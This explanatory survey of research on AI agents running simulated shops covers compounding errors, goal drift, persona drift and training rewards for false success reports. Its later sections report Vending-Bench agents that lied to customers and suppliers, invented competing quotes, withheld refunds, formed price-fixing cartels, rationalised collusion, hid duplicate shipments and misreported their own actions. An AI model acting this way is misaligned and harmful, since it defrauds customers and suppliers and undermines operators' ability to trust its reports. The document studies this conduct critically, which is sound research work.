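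Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, compared the task state implied by agents' actions with the true state in puzzles, customer service and simulated household chores. Errors came in clusters rather than independently. For a given average error rate, clustering means that more runs have no errors and the remaining runs have more errors each. Agents also kept taking individually valid steps after their understanding of the whole task had become wrong, so a monitor that checks one action at a time could miss the problem.

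Agents in the household tasks were able to recover from false beliefs, but other evidence is less encouraging. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting their own errors than errors from outside. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to fix through self-correction. An agent running a shop can get outside feedback from a stock count or a bank balance, but only if it checks them.

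### Errors that feed on themselves

A language model learns to write the text most likely to follow what it has just read, so a history full of mistakes may lead it to make another. The agent can also be misled by treating a false message as evidence. If its notes wrongly record that an order has arrived, it will reasonably try to stock the machine.

Sinha and colleagues edited the past answers in their adding task to vary how many were wrong. When the history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the history hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting older history helped.

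Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This is the main weakness of the theory as an explanation for failures in newer agents, which usually reason before they act. But the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, whereas an agent running a shop needs its history to know what it has ordered. o3-mini is also a reasoning model, yet it announced the next day in plain English for about 1,300 messages.

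Researchers have also edited agents' notes. In a block-building game in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent had wrongly noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It knew how to obtain blocks but built some of the lowest towers in its group. When the researchers erased every mention of the belief from its notes, its towers became significantly taller. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that the false note had kept the towers low.

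An agent can keep a false note in its memory even after seeing evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory placed it in a bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance, when it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room but not the pot's contents, and that error lasted several more updates even though the agent repeatedly observed an empty pot. Later, the memory became wrong about the room again.

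*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that, over a long period, repeatedly reads a few records from a store, answers a question and adds its answer to the store as a new record, never deleting anything. If 60% of the records are false and reading them leads the agent to write a false answer 75% of the time, the false share rises, which makes further false answers more likely. If 30% are false and the agent writes a false answer only 15% of the time, the false share slowly falls.

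In the experiments, stores of records tended to end up either mostly true or mostly false. Of the 220 runs that started with 90% false records, only 3.6% finished in a middle range, compared with the 20.6% expected if the results had been evenly spread. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the store became mostly false in all 20 runs. The average of all the runs described only 8.2% of them well.

Some obvious remedies failed. A filter that accepted only records consistent with the rest of the store left 99.3% of the store false, because it favoured records that agreed with the false majority. Labelling where records came from made no difference unless the labels were related to whether the records were true. The timing of verified facts mattered more than their number, since the first few steps usually decided whether a store would become mostly true or mostly false.

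Prior knowledge gave agents some protection against copying false records. When every record an agent read was false, it copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the real-world facts it knew least well and 41% of the time for those it knew best. A shop agent's records are probably closer to the facts it knew least well, since its training data can't include whether it ordered drinks last Tuesday.

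Chen and colleagues do not claim to know how often this happens in working systems. Their agents read records chosen at random, and choosing records by relevance changed the share of stores whose records were mostly false by 50 percentage points. Real agents can observe the world as well as read their notes.

*MerchantBench* (2026) put eight models in charge of a simulated online store for 365 days, with 98,843 real product records and 26 tools. The best configuration ended with 27.3% of human participants' average net assets. In the agents' memory, small errors had turned into lasting policies. Nobody tested the effect of editing those memories, so it's unclear how much of the gap they caused. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other long tasks, where agents patched individual problems instead of rechecking their original assumptions.

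### Goals that drift

An agent can also gradually stop pursuing its owner's goal even when it has its facts right. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then used news articles and emails to push it towards the other goal without ever ordering it to switch.

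The drift score compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it makes without pressure. If it normally puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal and this falls to 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. When given a simple statement of the profit goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A forceful instruction to ignore everything except the goal reduced drift considerably.

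In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents drifted more by failing to sell the stocks they already held than by buying the wrong new ones.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. The researchers then kept the user's messages but replaced the agents' replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random strings, as though the agents were continuing the pattern. Most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues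 call this result only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models released up to late 2025 and found almost no drift under pressure over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across all versions of the investment test. Other models often identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the old stocks.

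A business could easily create these conditions by installing a better model and keeping the old one's history. Drift was weaker in a second test, in which Menon and colleagues had agents rank patients in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Most models recovered well from an inherited history there. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing investments. Both tests have only two competing goals, while a shopkeeper must balance profit, customer service and the law.

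*MerchantBench* found signs of goal drift in its simulated stores. Some agents stayed busy but moved away from the goal of maximising their final net assets. Others gradually did less and stopped following up on earlier decisions, though this behaviour may not involve a new goal.

### A character that slips

Anthropic's theory of persona selection may explain why some agents claim to be human. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many characters, most of them people. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful AI assistant. The model can still produce the others, and the assistant retains human traits. Anthropic is unsure how complete this explanation is.

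Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested part of the idea on three openly available models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played up to 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and compared this with its activity when it behaved normally. They called the direction of the difference the Assistant axis, and could then push a model's activity along it while the model was writing.

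Pushing models away from the assistant persona made them misidentify themselves. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen 3 normally named its developer. After a push, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. This resembles the overnight messages about "eternal transcendence" in Anthropic's shop, though the published accounts of the shop include no measurements of its agents' internal activity.

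The models also drifted without deliberate steering. In conversations of up to 15 turns, they moved away from the assistant character when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked them about their own nature, but drifted only slightly when helping with code or writing. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous reply. This is evidence against the idea that a model's character simply weakens over time.

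A shopkeeper mostly receives practical requests, the kind that kept these models in character. But Lu and colleagues gave their models no role in the conversations where they drifted, while Claudius had a humanlike role. A better test would be to run a model as a shopkeeper for a long period and vary only its role.

### Rewards for pleasing people and seeming to succeed

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. If the people or programs giving the scores can't tell whether a task succeeded, they may reward a false report of success.

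Suppose an honest admission of failure earns 0.3 points. A false report of success earns one point if the grader doesn't check it, and nothing if the grader does. If graders check 20% of reports, false ones earn 0.8 points on average, so training will favour them. Honest admissions earn more on average only if graders check more than 70% of reports.

The habit could then spread to other situations. According to the persona selection theory, training a model on an answer also strengthens the kind of character that would give it. Anthropic therefore warns against training a model to deny knowing its instructions when it could say it can't share them, because it expects this to make the model more willing to lie in general.

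Anthropic's *persona vectors* research provides some evidence that habits such as flattering users and making up facts are traits of a model's character, and describes them as subtle changes of personality. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, researchers find the pattern behind such a trait by comparing answers that show it with answers that don't. They subtract the model's average internal activity in one group from that in the other, and can then monitor or adjust the resulting pattern. Anthropic's account of persona selection adds that training data, instructions and examples in a conversation can all strengthen such patterns, including the one for sycophancy.

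The investment tests bear more directly on how models respond when an owner and a customer disagree, since in a shop the owner writes the standing instructions and customers write many of the later messages. Menon and colleagues set a profit goal in the standing instructions, then added a user message asking the agent to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept the profit goal in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, usually followed the user. The newsroom shop that accepted forged board minutes also ran on Sonnet 4.5.

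Menon and colleagues suggest that these models may put helpfulness to the user first, but also that they may have recognised the test and tried to appear flexible. Arike and colleagues noticed while designing their experiments that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, for example by asking the agent to help pension funds. Neither finding shows that rewards in training caused the behaviour. To test that, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one with graders who check claims and one with graders who don't, and compare how often each gives false reports.

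### Explanations without access to the cause

Transluce suggested that o3 made up accounts of its work because it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning would not fully solve the problem, because even a complete history contains only text, not the calculations that produced it.

A model's answer may not match its reasoning trace, even when the trace is visible. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model's reasoning correctly concluded yes, but its answer began with "No". It then corrected itself and apologised. Anthropic suspects the model has a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. There is no sign of this tendency in the short reasoning trace.

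The experiments with the Assistant axis offer a clearer case, although Lu and colleagues did not design them to study explanations. The researchers had altered Qwen 3's internal activity, so they knew why it started claiming a human past. When it described its origins, the model said it had spent its childhood in São Paulo. A user who saw only the conversation could not have discovered the real cause by asking the model.

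*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites research in which models tended to justify their early errors instead of correcting them. In its own tests on mathematics problems, it classed 89% of 484 errors as "thinking traps", in which the model kept building on a false premise. The share was 80% for the largest of the four models. These errors were made in answering questions, so they don't show how a model would explain an earlier action.

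Models' accounts of themselves are sometimes accurate. Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end of a run, and the answers closely matched the measured drift. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But the agents could see which stocks they had bought, so they may have described their behaviour accurately without knowing what had caused it.

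The main weakness of the theory is that it predicts an agent will produce some explanation when challenged, but not whether the explanation will be false. To check the explanation, a researcher has to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Random failures or a consistent fault?

All four explanations are attempts to find a pattern in agents' mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a pattern there is by dividing a model's errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next.

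Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right price for a shirt is $20. If an agent always quotes $16, all of its error is bias, and its incoherence is 0. If another agent quotes $16 half the time and $24 otherwise, its average quote is correct, so all of its error is variance, and its incoherence is 1. The average squared error is 16 in both cases.

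In tests on science, programming and AI safety questions, models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made fewer errors overall but were sometimes more incoherent on the hardest questions. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but a shop can't do this with real actions such as placing an order.

According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the experiments don't settle whether this finding is right. Harder questions take more reasoning and may also produce more scattered mistakes, so longer reasoning may not be what causes the incoherence. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question, and found that the long ones were more incoherent although their accuracy was similar. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning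 of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. By the technical measure, a model that makes one random mistake in a million attempts is completely incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini in the summer of 2025 and did not study the mechanism behind their results. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

In the first vending simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied enormously from run to run, but within a bad run the agent could hold on to one false belief for weeks. Self-reinforcing errors would produce this combination. The agent might check its inventory before or after a delivery by chance, and its own messages would then preserve whatever it had concluded.

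### Which cause fits which episode

Persona drift is the best explanation for an agent that claims to be human, since models pushed away from the assistant persona made the same kind of claim. It doesn't explain why Claudius kept making the claim after customers corrected it. If a model's persona depends mostly on the latest message, a firm correction might have been enough to stop it. Claudius had already repeated the claim several times, and having those errors in its context could have led it to repeat them.

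Other invented identities need a different explanation. The story about a four-member pricing team reassured an employee worried about prices, which fits training to please people, but it did not change what the agent said about itself. The agent Kyle Law's supposed Stanford degree began as part of a role its founder had assigned, and the agent's memory then preserved it.

Rewards for apparent success could explain many false reports by agents about their own actions, including the report of a safety inspection that never took place. If such rewards are the usual cause, most false reports should be good news. The inspection report and HurumoAI's 200 imaginary test users fit that prediction, but the Replit agent's claim that its rollback function would not work was bad news and made the agent look worse.

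The theory also doesn't explain why o3-mini announced that it was advancing to the next day, since there was no customer to please. These announcements look more like the behavior in the experiment with nonsense replies, where agents continued a pattern that had stopped working. Ash's reports of user testing probably had two causes. A reward for apparent progress might explain the first report, and Ash's memory might explain the later ones.

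Agents often told rationalising stories after being challenged, which fits the theory that they explain their behaviour without access to its causes. GPT-5 described a hidden server after an employee doubted its shopping script, and Claudius produced the April Fool's story after people told it that it wasn't human. The report to the FBI fits this theory less well, because nobody had asked the agent to explain anything. Compounding errors explain it better, because the accusation followed from the agent's earlier false belief that the business was closed.

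A company with a complete log could test these explanations by restarting the agent many times from the moment before a false statement, changing one thing in each set of restarts. It might remove a false note in one set, a customer's insistence in another, and the agent's human name in a third. If the agent repeated the false statement in 60 of 100 unchanged restarts but only 40 of 100 without the note, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The test requires the original model, so the company would have to run it before the developer withdrew that model.

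## 2026: more profit and more deliberate deception in simulated businesses

By 2026 the strongest models could run a simulated business for a whole year without breaking down, and they made much more money than the models of early 2025. Some of that money came from customers and suppliers the agents had misled. Most of the evidence comes from one test and its variants, which Andon Labs introduced in November 2025.

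### A year of dishonest suppliers and refund requests

*Vending-Bench 2* keeps the starting money and daily fee of the first version, but a run now lasts a year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Andon Labs also made trading harder. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or promise one deal and deliver another. Honest suppliers still charge as much as they can, so the agent has to bargain. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers close, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

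The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Unsold stock no longer counts. The agent's instructions state that the balance is the sole measure and tell it to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) presents that sentence as the whole prompt, but the actual prompt is much longer and includes practical details such as delivery addresses.

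In the simulation, an agent that ignores a refund request keeps the money and, as a host of Latent Space remarked, faces no consequences for lying about it. A real shop would risk bad reviews and disputed card payments, so dishonesty would probably be less profitable there.

The Arena is a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location. They share suppliers, can see each other's stock, and can email, trade and send each other money, but each is scored on its own balance. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, which makes price wars likely and gives agents a reason to agree on prices.

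### Opus 4.6 and the refund that never came

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59 in February 2026, beating the previous record of $5,478.16 by Google's Gemini 3. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs used to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether anything interesting had happened in a model's runs, and that it had found nothing worth reporting. For Opus 4.6, it listed lies, price cartels and the exploitation of another agent's desperate situation.

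One simulated customer asked for a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar. In its reasoning, the agent weighed honesty against cost and noted that it could skip the refund "since every dollar matters". It lied to the customer, saying the refund was coming, and never sent it.

Whether the agent deceived the customer or broke a promise depends on the order of these steps. Petersson described the agent considering whether to skip the refund and then emailing the promise, which would make the email a deception. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the agent agreed first and backed out later. In that case, the agent may have intended to pay when it wrote and broken its promise afterward.

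The invented quotes are less ambiguous. After a supplier had already offered a discount, the agent replied that other distributors were quoting around $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of chips. According to Inc., Andon Labs found that the agent had made these quotes up. This was also a false action report, because the agent implied it had received quotes from several companies. A real supplier who believed the quotes would have given up part of its margin for nothing, which is an externality in the strict sense.

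In the Arena, Opus 4.6 competed with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Opus 4.5. It organised a cartel and fixed the price of bottled water at $3 with one rival. When GPT-5.2's machine sold out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its Kit Kat price by 75%. These are different kinds of conduct, though press accounts list them together. A shop may usually charge more when a competitor runs out, but agreeing prices with a competitor is illegal in the United States even if nobody lies.

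The next Claude models behaved similarly. Opus 4.7 earned more, an average of $10,936.76, and Petersson thought its conduct was about the same. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview described how the model made a competitor a dependent wholesale customer, threatened to cut off supplies and dictated the competitor's prices. The Arena instructions in that test included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of outside notes on the safety report.

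OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, although it averaged only $7,523.84 when it ran a business alone. It cited real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, while Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none of them. GPT-5.5's one lapse was joining some price cartels.

Petersson said that OpenAI's and Google's models almost never behaved like Claude in these tests, but that they might just be better at hiding it. This caution is reasonable, since Andon Labs identified many of Claude's lies by reading its reasoning, and it can't read every model's reasoning. Cartels are easier to compare across models because the agents have to arrange them by email.

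### Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no lies about refunds and no attempts to control a competitor's supplies. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. It also did much worse than earlier Claude models, which might suggest that honesty reduces profit.

The details don't support that reading, because Opus 4.8's mistakes did not make it more honest. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine nearly empty. When sales stopped, it refused to cut the price of a Coke because it was pursuing "premium positioning".

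Andon Labs also found a possible technical cause. At the maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled sooner and it had to summarise its history more than twice as often, losing details each time. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run and kept overlapping notes under names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". At a lower reasoning setting it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

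The agent fixed prices quite openly. In one trace, it considered whether another agent might report it for "collusion". It noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but decided that the rules didn't forbid coordination and called coordination "a business strategy". It then agreed to the price-fixing deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In other messages, it warned rivals who broke such agreements that it could outlast them in a price war.

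When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that avoids cartels only for fear of punishment may form them when it expects none, which makes Opus 4.8's refusals less reassuring. But the reasons each model gave may not be what caused its behaviour.

### Fable 5 and "market stabilization"

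Two weeks later, in June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the earlier behaviour had partly returned. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote. It also planned to sell stock to a rival and lock him into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 always refused them. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

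Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share that were attempts to coordinate prices was more than twice as large. These figures imply that it sent more than twelve times as many price-coordination emails. Part of the difference in cartels may therefore reflect how much more often Fable 5 emailed its rivals.

None of this made Fable 5 successful. It earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting and came last in the Arena games.

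Andon Labs paid more attention to how the model described its conduct to itself. The clearest example comes from a single run, in which the agent wrote early on that price-fixing was "off the table" because it was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later, when it and a rival called Owen were losing money by repeatedly undercutting each other by a penny, it considered proposing an agreement. It now wrote that it was uncertain whether explicit coordination would violate competition rules, that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", and that at worst Owen would ignore the proposal.

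This is an example of rationalisation. The agent had already called the proposed conduct illegal, but the conduct now had a gentler name, and the agent expressed doubt about something it had earlier stated without qualification.

More broadly, Andon Labs thinks models misbehave if their training environment rewards misconduct, but make excuses to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. The traces support only part of this. They show that Fable 5 could recognise price-fixing as wrong and pursue it anyway, but provide much less evidence about whether the model was protecting a view of itself.

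An agent that had convinced itself it was doing nothing wrong would hardly need "plausible deniability", which is a defence against other people's accusations. In two other traces, Fable 5 called its plan "technically collusion" and went ahead. In one of them, it first weighed the risk against a payoff that "could be significant" and gave no excuse.

In another trace, the agent gave a different kind of reason, noting that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If the agent is right, no real person loses money, and many people would accept that as a justification. The reason is a rationalisation only if the agent would also find a reason to withhold money from a real customer.

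The agent's change of mind about Owen may have a simpler explanation. The earlier refusal may have dropped out of the context window or been lost when the agent summarised its history. The model may also raise ethical objections on one attempt and write a sales pitch on the next, the kind of inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured. Or training may have rewarded both profitable actions and respectable language, so that the model produces both without either controlling the other.

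To help show whether forgetting was the cause, researchers could restart the run many times just before the proposal to Owen, with and without the agent's earlier statement that such agreements are illegal. A second experiment could forbid the agent to use softer names for price-fixing. If it formed just as many cartels, describing price-fixing as stabilising the market probably had little effect on its decisions.

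Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect and accepts misconduct that is hard to flag. But proposing a cartel by email leaves written proof with a competitor who can report it. The model may instead have seen more training examples that treat insurance fraud as a crime than examples that treat friendly emails about prices as one.

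In another example, from NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, the agent told a rival, "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match the rival's prices. This example is weaker than it sounds, because the agent may have been obeying the law. American law generally allows a shop to copy a competitor's price as long as the two have no agreement.

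### Opus 5 and its two different scores

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, averaged $11,181.87 when running a business alone. This was the best result so far, but its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 was well within the margins of error, which exceeded $1,000 for both averages.

In Arena, however, Opus 5 came second. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

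Several press reports mixed up the results of the two tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's winning balance against the other two models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) states that the model reached that figure while breaking agreements with rival agents. The figure actually comes from the test in which the agent runs its business alone and has no rivals. Readers of these reports could easily conclude that breaking agreements had produced the record.

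In the Arena, the agents knew that their competitors were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms for them. They could also write to "management", which answered every message with the same acknowledgement of receipt and never intervened.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells one exchange from TechCrunch's coverage. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5, whose water sales fell to zero overnight, accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, then matched the lower price. Sol responded by asking management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

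The incentive to cheat on such a deal is strong when customers buy whatever is cheapest. Suppose 300 people want a bottle. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. If one agent charges $2.14 instead, it sells all 300 and makes $192, until the others notice.

Across the Arena games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Breaking a truce that kept prices up harmed the other agents but helped customers, who paid less. The number is therefore better evidence that Opus 5's promises were unreliable than that it harmed the public. Forming the cartels was the greater harm to customers, and Opus 5 proposed or joined one in each of its six games. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements, such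 as dividing products between the agents.

Opus 5 also paid only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished first. The difference was about $108 a game, or 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance, so Opus 5 gained very little by withholding almost all the money customers had asked for. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the refund emails would save money and tokens, since it could see no clear penalty.

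Days before these results appeared, Anthropic said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be correct, because a model that rarely deceives across a wide range of tests can still do so often in one setting that rewards profit and never punishes lying.

### Newer models still lie to suppliers

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports results for three new models, each tested in six solo runs and all competing against one another in four Arena games. The table adds earlier models for comparison. Arena averages from different rounds aren't comparable, because the competitors changed.

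| Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | Cartels, broken truces, almost no refunds |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | – | Invented quotes, no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
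| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it, paid refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | No cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Neither a model's profit nor its developer reliably predicted its conduct. The most profitable model was also the most honest, so an agent does not need to lie to do well. GPT-6 Sol, from the same developer, came second and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

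Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number deliberately. This roughly separates deception from confabulation. The first condition is slightly too broad, since a model can overlook a figure in a long context, but it works even when nobody can read the model's reasoning.

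Opus 5.5 met this standard. On day 200 of one run, it sent a new supplier a list of prices that a previous distributor had supposedly charged. Andon Labs compared the list with the agent's purchase records and found that every price was between 78% and 80% of what the agent had actually paid. A faulty memory would have made some prices too high and others too low, so the nearly constant ratio means that the agent calculated them. It also claimed that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted "months".

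In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price. Thirteen steps later, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. If these had been real companies, the lie would have cut the price by 26% at the second supplier's expense and taken a customer from the first.

The same model considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The changes between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 affected cartels much more than invented quotes. This is evidence against treating misconduct as a single trait that a developer can reduce.

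Grok 4.7, from one of Elon Musk's companies, went further by making concealment a policy. When a supplier sent the same shipment twice, the agent kept quiet and wrote in its notes that it should conceal duplicate shipments. Such a note can lead the agent to repeat the deception.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model suspected throughout the year that it was being tested, and it traded so timidly that its orders were too small to get wholesale prices.

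Andon Labs illustrates all this conduct with quotations but gives few rates, such as the number of lies per hundred emails to suppliers. Its posts show that a model did something at least once, and often repeatedly, but they are less useful for comparing how honest different models are.

### Was the agent only playing a game?

Critics of these tests point to the prompt, in which Andon Labs tells the agent to do whatever it takes. Andon Labs also scores the agent only on money, and no real person can lose anything in the simulation. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar elsewhere, and the agent may likewise treat the exercise as a game in which tricks are allowed.

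Petersson and Backlund take the objection seriously. They told Latent Space that they discuss a similar question internally, whether a model should kill someone in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* if a user asks. Nobody worries about a human player doing this, because people can tell a game from reality. Petersson was not sure that models always can. Developers train them in many simulations, often while telling them that the situation is real, so a model might behave in a real shop as it did in simulation. He also expects many businesses to use equally aggressive prompts, and doubts that an instruction to make money should be enough to make a model lie.

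Andon Labs has tried changing the prompt. When it told models that their score depended only on how ethical they were, the misconduct stopped. Prompts between that extreme and an aggressive demand for profit produced intermediate amounts of misconduct. A model behaved even worse when told that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody.

These results partly support the critics. The agents were responding to the instructions, and an owner who asks for decent conduct will probably get more of it. TechRepublic reports that in a separate test of AI managers, an explicit instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

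The last result is harder for the critics to explain. If the agents had already been certain that they were in a game, telling them so should have changed nothing. Their behaviour got worse, so some of them were probably unsure beforehand and misbehaved anyway. Or they may have taken the statement as permission. Andon Labs has described these experiments only in conversation and without numbers, so the size of the effects is unclear.

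Differences between models are further evidence that the prompt is not the only cause of the deception. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.7 had the same goal, yet one never lied and the other invented quotes. The prompt may encourage deception, but training also seems to affect how a model responds.

The objection matters less to a shop owner than to a philosopher. It is ordinary to tell a business agent to maximise profit, and few owners would think to add that it mustn't invent a supplier's prices. If the agent treats that omission as permission, the supplier still loses money.

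### Online stores with a human baseline

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, which designed the test, ran it and chose the examples. *MerchantBench* separately measures how well agents run a business. It tested eight models, each with two kinds of scaffolding, one minimal and one with built-in planning, memory and code execution. Each combination had three runs of one simulated year, 48 in all.

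Its main advantage is that people did the same task. Three participants with no online selling experience ended the year with average net assets of about 217,600 yuan. The best configuration ended with roughly 59,400 yuan, or 27.3% of that average.

*Vending-Bench 2* gives a similar impression, but its comparison is weaker. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, and GPT-6 Astra averages about 25% of that. Petersson calls the $63,000 a best guess, whereas *MerchantBench* measured its human result. The two percentages are probably close by coincidence, since the tests differ in their models, markets and starting conditions.

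*MerchantBench* also records fines, store ratings and the share of orders that go wrong, so it measures some side effects that a bank balance doesn't show. The human participants paid an average of 5,622 yuan in fines, nearly 1% of their sales, and had problems with 12.5% of their orders. Judging whether agents treat customers worse than people do requires a human baseline like this. *Vending-Bench 2* has none for conduct, and an inexperienced person told to do whatever it takes might also invent a competing quote.

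Fines and ratings still don't show whether an agent lied. A late parcel can lead to the same fine whether the seller was careless or dishonest, and a supplier who believed a false quote won't complain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another year-long simulation, gives an agent 100,000 yuan and up to four stores on a Chinese marketplace. It scores six abilities separately, including negotiation and avoiding fraud, but the agent's own honesty isn't one of them. An agent that bargained well by inventing quotes could look like a skilled negotiator unless someone read its emails.

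Andon Labs has since begun *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which models think up and run real businesses. In early results, Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177.

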